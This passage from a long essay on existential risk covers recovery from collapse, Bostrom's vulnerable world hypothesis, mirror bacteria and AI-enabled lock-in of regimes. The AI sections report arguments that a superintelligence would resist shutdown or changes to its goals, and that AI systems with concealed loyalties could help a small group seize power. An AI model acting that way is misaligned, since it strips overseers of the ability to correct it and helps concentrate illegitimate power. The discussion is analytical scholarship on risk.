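The record of past survival may overstate how safe people would be after a collapse had weakened them. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world already under stress from enormous volcanic eruptions, and such combinations probably made several past mass extinctions so severe. Survivors of a nuclear war might face an epidemic while they were short of food and greenhouse gases were still changing the climate. Bostrom also pointed out in 2002 that a long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because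 observers can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however unlikely that was.

As in the earlier transition model, the chance of recovery depends on how the rate of recovery compares with the rate of extinction. The table below gives the share of collapsed worlds that would recover before dying out if both rates stayed constant. Its last column assumes, purely for illustration, that the survivors are about a hundred times as vulnerable as early humans.

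| Average time needed to recover | Extinction chance of 1 in 870,000 a year | Extinction chance of 1 in 8,700 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 99 per cent recover | 64 per cent recover |
| 50,000 years | 95 per cent recover | 15 per cent recover |
| 1 million years | 47 per cent recover | 1 per cent recover |

At the lower extinction rate, a collapse would remove 90 per cent of the chance of recovering only if recovery took nearly 8 million years on average. At the higher rate, about 78,000 years would be enough. A delay of a few thousand years is therefore no great threat to the long-term future unless the survivors are in unusual danger throughout it. This conclusion does not hold if the last step to industry is impossible, because the survivors could then never recover.

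### Recovery with worse values or institutions

A civilisation that regained all its technology after a collapse could still be worse than the one before it. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse for later progress than those dominant today. The grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving also considers whether a catastrophe short of extinction could send humanity in a "less favorable direction".

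How good a recovered civilisation's prospects are could matter more than the chance of recovery. Suppose the future is worth 100 without a collapse, and humanity has a 95 per cent chance of recovering from one. If the recovered civilisation has equally good prospects, the collapse removes 5 per cent of the expected value. If its prospects are worth only 60, the expected value falls by 43 per cent, to 57. For the loss to exceed 90 per cent at the same chance of recovery, those prospects would have to be worth less than about 10.5.

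There is some reason to expect worse institutions after a collapse. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after ordinary disasters, but those people can expect outside help. Rodriguez expected that after a global collapse, armed groups would seize food and let their competitors starve. Such groups might then found the first new states. The early years would also be harsher because most of the world now specialises and depends on trade for other goods. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of a book by Luke Kemp, describes how a region that specialised in one crop and bought everything else would suffer when long-distance trade ended.

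Kemp's history also gives a reason not to assume the change would be for the worse. Most accounts of fallen empires come from the rich, who had the most to lose, but he looks at how the average person lived. The former subjects of an extractive empire may be better off after it falls. Nobody knows whether a recovered world would be more or less free than ours, and today's institutions are not the best possible.

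Belfield's concern must also meet the test of permanence. If rebuilding took 5,000 years, the first warlords' values would have to survive some 200 generations before they could shape a new industrial civilisation. Such values would be more likely to survive a fast recovery, when emergency governments might keep their powers as technology returned. Even then, something would have to stop later generations from reforming those governments.

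### What would make a collapse existential

The verdict on nuclear war would change if researchers found that the cooling would end nearly all food production in both hemispheres for longer than the survivors' food could last. Higher estimates of deaths in the north would not be enough to change it. The finding would have to account for farming in the places where models still allow it, fishing, and other foods that people could produce with little sunlight.

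For a pandemic, the corresponding finding would be an agent that reached isolated groups and persisted without human hosts. The clearest candidate is mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the group thought it likely that such bacteria would resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If they spread through soil and water, even a remote island might not be safe, and survivors could fall ill while their crops failed. The separate groups in Rodriguez's calculation would then survive or die out together.

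A collapse that left many survivors could still be an existential catastrophe if they could never industrialise again. Showing this would require evidence that the remaining coal, charcoal, water power and scrap metal could not together support industrialisation, even for people who knew it was possible. A lasting change in climate could also prevent recovery. Jehn doubts that the stable, warm conditions in which farming arose will necessarily continue, and if most of the world became unfit for crops, there might be too few people to sustain industry. This would be an existential catastrophe, rather than a very long dark age, only if the bad climate outlasted the survivors or took up a large part of the time that humanity could otherwise have had.

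## Testing whether a dangerous technology can be withdrawn

Survivors who rebuilt after a collapse might also rebuild whatever had caused it. Bostrom suggested that recovery could fail because tiny groups knew how to bring down any civilisation, and he had in mind knowledge that nobody could erase. People can't un-invent things, but whether this makes every sufficiently dangerous invention a point of no return depends on what exactly they cannot undo.

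A discovery is knowledge of how to do something. Deployment puts that knowledge to use and builds the factories, stockpiles and habits that go with it. A release puts something into the environment that lasts or multiplies without further human help.

| Step | What it would take to undo it | The protection humanity loses if nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Everyone forgets the method and nobody finds it again | Ignorance of how to cause the harm |
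| Deployment | The owners give up the technology or stop using it | A shortage of people with the means to cause the harm |
| Release | The substance or organism dies out, decays or is small enough in extent for people to remove | The ability to keep the harm in one place |

None of these steps is an existential catastrophe by itself. Physicists have known how to make nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and nobody expects them to forget. The United States and the Soviet Union deployed most of the 70,000 warheads that existed in 1986, and governments have since dismantled the majority. Humanity has survived both the knowledge and the weapons, but as long as the knowledge lasts, it cannot rely on ignorance to prevent nuclear war. An irreversible step leads to an existential catastrophe only if the remaining protections also fail and the resulting loss is permanent.

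### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has not yet drawn one, and he credits luck rather than careful policy.

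The image comes from a short passage in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which described a black ball as something easy to make that causes extremely widespread harm and against which no effective defence is feasible. The later definition also covers technologies that create strong incentives for destruction even if only governments can use them, and it counts ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies.

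Bostrom's main example is a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but he could have persuaded them only by explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In the more hopeful version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity under strict surveillance. In the worse version, civil wars continue until nobody can put a bomb together.

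Even that would not remove the danger, because survivors would remember the method or their descendants would rediscover it. The bombs would return once a new society could make sheet glass and generate electricity. Easy nuclear weapons could therefore make civilisation collapse repeatedly, though probably not forever, since a later civilisation might find a defence or die out.

### What counts as a vulnerable world

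The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which he finds in the present one:

- States cannot monitor and stop individuals reliably enough to make crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
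- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where national security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

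Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting more than a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

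Humanity could recover from a disaster of either size. Rodriguez thought extinction exceedingly unlikely even if half the world's people died, provided the infrastructure survived. A world can therefore be vulnerable without facing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a separate, stronger hypothesis that some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic political change. He supposed that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Anyone who cites the weaker hypothesis as evidence of existential risk still has to explain why the world would not recover.

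Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction is so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it | Whichever nuclear power strikes first can destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation |
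| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | The climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the world by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people decide to use it | A physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into "strange" matter |

Physicists consider the last example extremely unlikely, but their analysis could contain a mistake. Bostrom points to the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two main isotopes of lithium would contribute to the explosion. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. A similar oversight in the earlier calculations about igniting the atmosphere could have ended human history if the atmosphere had been able to burn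 that way.

A vulnerability can also end. The danger from easily made nuclear weapons would end if people found an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if they lost the ability to make the bombs. If neither happened, the world would be permanently vulnerable. This vulnerability is not itself a permanent loss, but it gives such a loss more time to occur. With a constant 1 per cent chance of devastation per year, the total chance is about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century.

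### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively and strengthening global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention because it would hardly be realistic and would amount to permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not be worth making bombs easier to build.

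Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want destruction, would lower the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. To see why, suppose that 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and that the number of users needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Cutting the 10,000 to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed is above 5,000. The probability of that is log 2 ÷ log 10,000, or about 7.5 per cent.

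Bostrom concludes that a general protection against black balls would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to intervene. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The system would do little about type 2a vulnerabilities, where governments themselves are the danger. Protecting against those would require an institution able to ban a weapon everywhere and inspect every country.

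Waiting for a clear threat before building such institutions might fail, because treaties take decades, and a blogger could explain how to misuse a new scientific result within days of its publication. Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system a later government could turn on. Requiring several independent parties to approve each use might reduce the danger, though he does not claim to know how well this would work.

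Bostrom warned before his critics did that the remedy could produce a lasting tyranny. In a note to the black-ball passage of 2013, he wrote that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would create very significant existential risks of its own. In the 2019 paper, he says little about these risks and leaves open whether the remedies would be desirable overall. His one reply is that a well-designed system begun in a calm period might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build in a crisis.

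The low threshold for devastation makes the objection stronger. In the invented five-state model used earlier, a collapse reduced the expected value of the future by 9 per cent and a permanent lock-in reduced it by 100 per cent. On those figures, a surveillance system that was certain to prevent an otherwise inevitable collapse would still do the long-term future more harm than good if it had more than about a 9 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny. The calculation leaves out the deaths the collapse would cause, which are a strong reason to accept some risk. But the need to prevent devastation justifies surveillance as a way to reduce existential risk only if the black ball threatens a loss about as permanent as the tyranny.

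### Whether defences could catch up

Disaster looks inevitable in the urn model only if each draw is independent of earlier ones. If every invention had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, humanity would have even odds of drawing one within about 700 inventions and would be certain to draw one eventually. Critics reply that drawing a white ball can change the colour of those still in the urn. Advances in medicine, for example, have made some possible engineered diseases less dangerous than they would have been in 1900. If such progress reduced the chance of a black ball quickly enough, people could go on inventing for ever and have a fair chance of never drawing one, just as a cycle of collapses could continue for ever if the chance of breakout fell fast enough.

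Later technology has sometimes made an earlier invention less dangerous. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could hide nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Strategists widely believe that this made a first strike less tempting, even though the missiles could not protect any city from attack. The gain may not last, as Bostrom notes that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten to make hidden weapons easier to find.

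Bostrom accepts that defences may arrive. He told the magazine Inverse that the urn might also hold "golden balls" that protect against black ones, but that he did not know in which order they would come out. The order matters because a vaccine developed ten years after the disease it prevents may come too late. Bostrom also allows that destruction could remain easier than defence even at technological maturity, in which case further research would not remove the vulnerability. The critics are right that a black ball is not inevitable, but for any given technology somebody still has to show that a defence is possible, affordable and likely to arrive in time.

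Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as a lottery. New technologies depend on older ones, so he proposes that researchers map these dependencies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and identify the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares the map to a mechanic's knowledge of a car, which allows a repair without replacing every part. Bostrom had already conceded that people may get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it. But a detailed map would have a drawback, because, as he notes in another context, assessing a danger can spread the information needed to cause it.

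### Who would want devastation

The size of the apocalyptic residual may depend on how societies respond to the threat. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism is an important cause of people's desire to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If heavy surveillance drove people to similar despair, it would increase the number of people it was meant to stop. Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalise those they have embittered.

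Ćirković calls for research into how often this happens, since a character in a novel is not evidence. The effect would also have to be large to defeat the purpose of surveillance. A system that stopped 90 per cent of attempts would increase the number of successes only if it made attempts more than ten times as common. But if the weapon is so powerful that one success is enough, reducing the number might not save anyone. His proposal also has the advantage that fewer totalitarian movements would be good even if no black ball exists.

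### Mirror bacteria

The mirror bacteria mentioned earlier do not exist yet, but they are the clearest current case of a technology that people might be unable to withdraw. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components, and mirror bacteria would reverse both. Existing life could not evolve into them, because every such molecule would have to reverse at once, but scientists might one day make them in a laboratory.

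In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of these 38 scientists had hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria both depend on the shape of molecules, so they might fail against mirror bacteria. The environment could then become a continuing source of infection.

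A release of mirror bacteria might be impossible to reverse. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror-image antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror-image viruses that would attack the bacteria. They thought these were very unlikely to stop or reverse a worldwide spread, because nobody could apply them across whole ecosystems and the bacteria would keep evolving. A field of treated crops might survive while the surrounding forest remained infected. Even if later technology supplied a defence, the difficulty would be deploying it widely enough.

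Laboratory safeguards would not be enough either. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, or someone might deliberately remove the dependence. Once one team had succeeded, others could repeat its work without any safeguard. Creating even a harmless version would therefore make a dangerous release easier, and nobody could undo the discovery.

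Much of this is uncertain. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to study, and the evidence about immunity comes partly from experiments with individual mirror proteins. Mirror bacteria would also have more trouble finding food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, and nobody knows how far this would limit their spread. Adamala and colleagues say that most of them began as sceptics, and that they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They give no probability for this, but add that mirror bacteria able to infect fewer species could still do irreversible harm.

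Irreversible harm to ecosystems is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. If people could protect enough farmland and shelter to sustain a technological civilisation, humanity might retain most of its potential in a much poorer natural world. The argument that the risk is existential depends on the more extreme possibility that the bacteria would also reach every group of survivors and destroy their food. An assessor would have to estimate how likely that is separately from the chance that a release could not be recalled.

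The warning about mirror bacteria has changed the kind of danger they pose. In Bostrom's classification, a type 0 disaster happens when well-coordinated people go ahead because they have underestimated the risk. Researchers who accept the warning would not go ahead, so the greater concern is now someone who ignores it. At present that person would need enormous resources and expertise, but if the work became cheap and easy, mirror bacteria could become a type 1 vulnerability.

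Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. When they wrote, further meetings were planned in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies had begun an independent study.

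These steps are voluntary, and it is harder to decide where a binding rule should draw the line. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and some may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue without new restrictions. They recommend that funders refuse to support attempts to create mirror organisms, and that governments also consider controls on components that would bring someone close to making one. The two writers in Think Global Health acknowledge that nobody has settled what those rules should be or how to enforce them. Waiting sacrifices comparatively little, since the expected benefits are small and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. There is also time to settle the rules, because the scientists think the technology is at least a decade away.

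### A technology that people did withdraw

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the usual example of a harmful technology that the world gave up. They damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Bostrom contrasts the agreement's success with the slow progress on global warming. Chemists still know how to make CFCs, but governments could reverse their deployment because industry found substitutes and did not need the gases badly enough to resist for long.

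The release is slowly reversing itself. CFC-12, one of the most widely used of these gases, stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average, so roughly 37 per cent of it would remain 100 years after the last emission. But CFC-12 does not multiply, so once emissions stop, the amount can only fall, and the ozone layer can recover without anyone collecting the gas. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, could grow back to their former numbers from a small population left behind after a clean-up.

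Governments acted on CFCs only after the gases had damaged the ozone layer, according to Think Global Health. That was soon enough because the damage became visible while it was still limited. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Bostrom imagines a history in which industry had used them on a far greater scale and their dramatic effects on the climate had appeared only after a long delay. Governments might then have banned them just as firmly and still been too late, because the gas already in the air would have kept warming the planet for generations.

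## Testing whether AI could make a regime or its goals permanent

A world government strong enough to stop every easily made weapon might also be too strong for anyone to remove. History gives little reason to expect such a government to last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Anyone who claims that artificial intelligence could make a regime permanent has to explain why it would not be undone as these were.

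The explanation has to cover every way in which regimes end, because escape rates add up. Suppose each of six causes gives a regime about a 10 per cent chance of ending per century. Together they would end it after about 170 years on average. If technology removed five of the six, the regime would still last only about 1,000 years on average. To have even odds of surviving a million years, it would need a total chance of ending below about 7 in 100,000 per century.

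### From the singleton to *AGI and Lock-in*

In 2002 Bostrom simply assumed that his repressive world government was stable. Both that government and his superintelligence with faulty goals would be singletons. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another.

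Some singletons would be good, since they could prevent arms races and other conflicts that separate states cannot resolve. Bostrom worried that a bad one would escape the pressures that now limit bad government. When a state stagnates, competitors may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions and examples may inspire reform. A singleton would face no such outside pressure, and Bostrom added that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. His sketch covers rivals and revolts, but not what happens when the rulers die or change their minds.

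In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom claimed that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to do this, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. But even if it resisted people, its goals might still change over millions of years as it learned new things and built successors.

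Finnveden and colleagues examined whether AI could make an institution or its goals permanent. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. With AGI, they argue, people could store detailed values without loss and, with enough investment, build AI-run institutions that competently pursue those values. They think such an institution could last for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They discuss what is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

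Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the future "locked in" once a great deal of the earlier uncertainty about how it will turn out has gone. *What is lock-in?* reports an earlier, narrower definition from Riedel, on which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change. Ord's definition in *The Precipice* depends on what people are able to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoided that approach because it is hard to say what an agent "could" do if someone built it not to want to. On their definition, a dictator who could relent at any time but almost certainly never will has locked in the future. This matches the reading of "permanent" as "very unlikely to be reversed". They admit one drawback, that the definition also covers a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. A lock-in is therefore an existential catastrophe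 only if what it fixes is bad enough.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky counted lock-in among the weakest points in his series of essays on why this century may matter so much, and called his main discussion of it hand-wavy. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but its argument is about technology that does not exist yet.

### How regimes have ended

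| How regimes have ended | Example | How advanced AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader dies and the successors want something else | Egyptians restored the old religion after Akhenaten | Keep the leader, or an AI with the leader's goals, in charge indefinitely |
| Soldiers or officials join a revolt, or let it happen | The Petrograd garrison joined the revolution that removed the Tsar in 1917 | Give their work to AI systems loyal to the regime |
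| Outsiders invade, or set an attractive example | Spanish conquerors and their local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century | Unite the world under one power, or make defence far easier than attack |
| New technologies and ideas change what people value | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Exhaust the supply of new inventions, or control which ones spread |
| A natural disaster breaks the state | Droughts, floods and epidemics have upended many societies | Keep copies of everything in many places, with energy that does not depend on sunlight |

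Ageing may matter less to a regime's survival than it seems. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power before old age removes them, while the few who die in office leave the system to someone with other ideas. Immortality would make a regime last only if something else had already stopped its enemies from overthrowing it.

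In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would be stable. People's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a person might pursue its own happiness at the expense of the others. Each copy of Stalin, for example, might want to be the one in charge. Finnveden and colleagues think newly designed AI systems would work better than copies of a person, because their makers could give them all a goal that doesn't refer to any one of them.

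An AI could also preserve a founder's intentions better than a written text can. The Bible's writers recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to know how they would judge a moral problem raised by a new technology. A regime could store an AI that thoroughly understands its constitution and restart it whenever a dispute arose. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

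Copying would protect the stored mind from decay. Suppose that a regime keeps three copies and corrects any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a probability p of suffering the same error before the next check, and the errors are independent, the chance that the wrong version wins the vote is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The use of redundant copies to preserve information is the most secure part of the argument. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that most of three copies are wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and with nine about 1 in 80 million. Engineers already have error-correcting codes that are far more efficient than plain copying. One meteor could still destroy every copy in a building, so the regime would have to spread them around the world.

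The next threat to a regime is revolt, because every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. If loyal AI systems did their work, no revolt could succeed by winning these people over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that replacing people with AI in this way could also help a small group seize power. The group might use AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems that conceal their loyalties, or sole access to the most capable AI.

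A regime that no longer needed people's help could still face an armed uprising. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme precaution of assigning one AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for around $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world GDP. Historically, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would lower the cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year, so the scheme could be fairly cheap or ruinous. Finnveden and colleagues expected AGI both to lower the price and to make the world much richer.

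They doubt that a regime would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for places beyond its reach. MacAskill thinks that a future dictatorship might not need surveillance at all, because it could design the preferences of nearly all new beings, most of them AI, so that they sincerely approved of the government. This would remove the hidden discontent that past revolutions drew on, although the population would be reliably loyal only if the design worked as intended.

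Outside rivals can destabilise a regime without invading it. Caplan argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A world government would have no outside rivals, so nobody could make such a comparison. No state has ever ruled the world, but Finnveden and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that none ever will, since a world government has been technically feasible for only a short time.

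New technologies have changed people's values as well as the balance of power. Farming led large groups to live close together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. This cause of change would end at technological maturity, when nothing important remained to invent. Even before then, a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless faction overtake a government that could produce any number of loyal AI workers and soldiers. But a regime that valued both its own power and its citizens' free opinions would remain vulnerable, because a technology that led citizens to want a different government would force it to give up one or the other.

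Natural disasters are rarer than any of these. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 for this century. A regime that faced only this risk, at the same level every century, would last a million years on average. An AI-run state should last longer, because machines do not catch diseases or need crops. Asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, and a state with nuclear power or stored energy could wait for the dust to clear. The brightening Sun would eventually end any regime that stayed on Earth.

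### Whether the goals would stay the same

Error correction protects the record of a goal, but an AI could still read that record correctly, learn something new and come to want something else. Any AI that governs a changing world has to keep learning. If its values are mixed up with its habits and beliefs, as people's seem to be, some of what it learns may change those values. Even a goal whose wording stays the same may come to mean something different if the AI's understanding of the words changes.

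Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. The regime could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. It could have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones and veto anything disastrous. For important decisions, it could start many copies of the original, inform each in a different way, and let them discuss and vote. If some argument still disturbed the systems that heard it, the regime could train simpler AI to recognise the argument and keep it away from them.

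The remedies have drawbacks. A judge restarted after 10,000 years would know nothing about the world whose disputes it had to settle, and the more it had to learn first, the more chances there would be for its values to shift. Voting works well only if the copies make independent mistakes, and identical minds are especially likely to share a blind spot. If a new argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misleading every copy in the same way, the vote of nine copies fails about once in 1,000 times rather than once in 80 million, and adding more copies does not help.

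A sufficiently fearful regime could avoid the problem by forbidding philosophy, halting technological progress and keeping society exactly as it is, which would leave it little to learn. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about regimes that last for millions of years on Earth because these could survive in complete stagnation. A stagnant regime would eventually end with the planet unless it had learned to travel to other stars before halting progress.

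They regard the case that a regime could store its goals and fend off enemies as solid, and the case that it could keep AI systems faithful as less certain. They know of no convincing reason why total stability should be impossible, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it did not meet an alien civilisation, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly well supported.

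Drift in a regime's values might be welcome if everyone who reflects on ethics for long enough comes to similar conclusions, wherever they start. In that case, only regimes that refused to reflect could keep bad values forever. Bostrom's wise singleton would be on its way to a good future, and the danger would come from rulers who suspected they might change their minds and took steps to prevent it. MacAskill thinks people might also prevent themselves from changing their minds once technology lets them edit their own beliefs. For example, zealots could choose to become so certain of their religion that no evidence could ever shake their belief.

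### What the argument requires

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is strongest for a single power that nobody can challenge. MacAskill describes two ways the world might become fixed without such a power. Countries could sign treaties and build AI systems to enforce them, provided each side could inspect the other's systems. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every power kept whatever it held, as rival groups might keep the star systems they had settled.

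Rivalry would still make a lock-in harder to maintain. Castles and trenches each favoured the defender only until attackers found ways to overcome them. A regime with rivals also cannot safely stop learning, which would be the surest protection against drift, because the others might overtake it. Robin Hanson has described a future in which competing groups of settlers vary and the fittest spread, which would allow much more change than MacAskill expects. A divided world would be an existential catastrophe only if the separate powers each went wrong, making nearly all of it bad, or if the rivalry itself destroyed most of the value.

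A distant alien civilisation may already exist, and it could be as strong as the regime or stronger when they first met. Finnveden and colleagues consider such a meeting the most likely way for an otherwise stable society to be disrupted. They estimate that this meeting is probably billions of years away, so it would not help anyone living under the regime in the next few million years.

Human rulers who wanted a lasting AI-run regime would also have to solve the alignment problem, the still unsolved problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a lock-in would require solving only an easier version of it. AI of about human ability would be enough, and a dominant regime could use slow and expensive checks because it could ban faster but less reliable competitors. The AI's values would not have to match the rulers' exactly. A ruler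 might rather leave power to an AI that mostly agreed with him and would never need a successor than to dozens of generations of heirs.

Imperfect enforcement could be enough, but it would have to be far better than any police force has achieved. If rebels make one serious attempt per century, each attempt must have less than about a 7 in 100,000 chance of success for the regime to have even odds of lasting a million years. If they make a hundred per century, the limit is about 7 in 10 million. The regime could learn from each failed attempt, so the rebels' chances might fall over time. Its greatest weakness may be its own centralisation. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain here about computer security, because a single flaw that would do only local damage in a divided world might disable a highly centralised one.

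### From a few years in power to a million

A ruler could meet these conditions gradually. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for ten years and use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, 17 of them cover more than a million years and 27 cover more than a billion. The regime's survival then depends on the chance of losing power in each period.

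| Chance of losing power in each period | Still in power after 17 periods | Still in power after 27 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 84 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 42 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

The result depends almost entirely on the periods doubling in length. If they stayed at ten years and the risk in each was 5 per cent, the regime would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. MacAskill explains how leaders might lengthen their hold, but he does not show that they could do so 17 times in a row. Each new period would be longer than any before it, so the leaders would have to prepare for dangers they had never seen.

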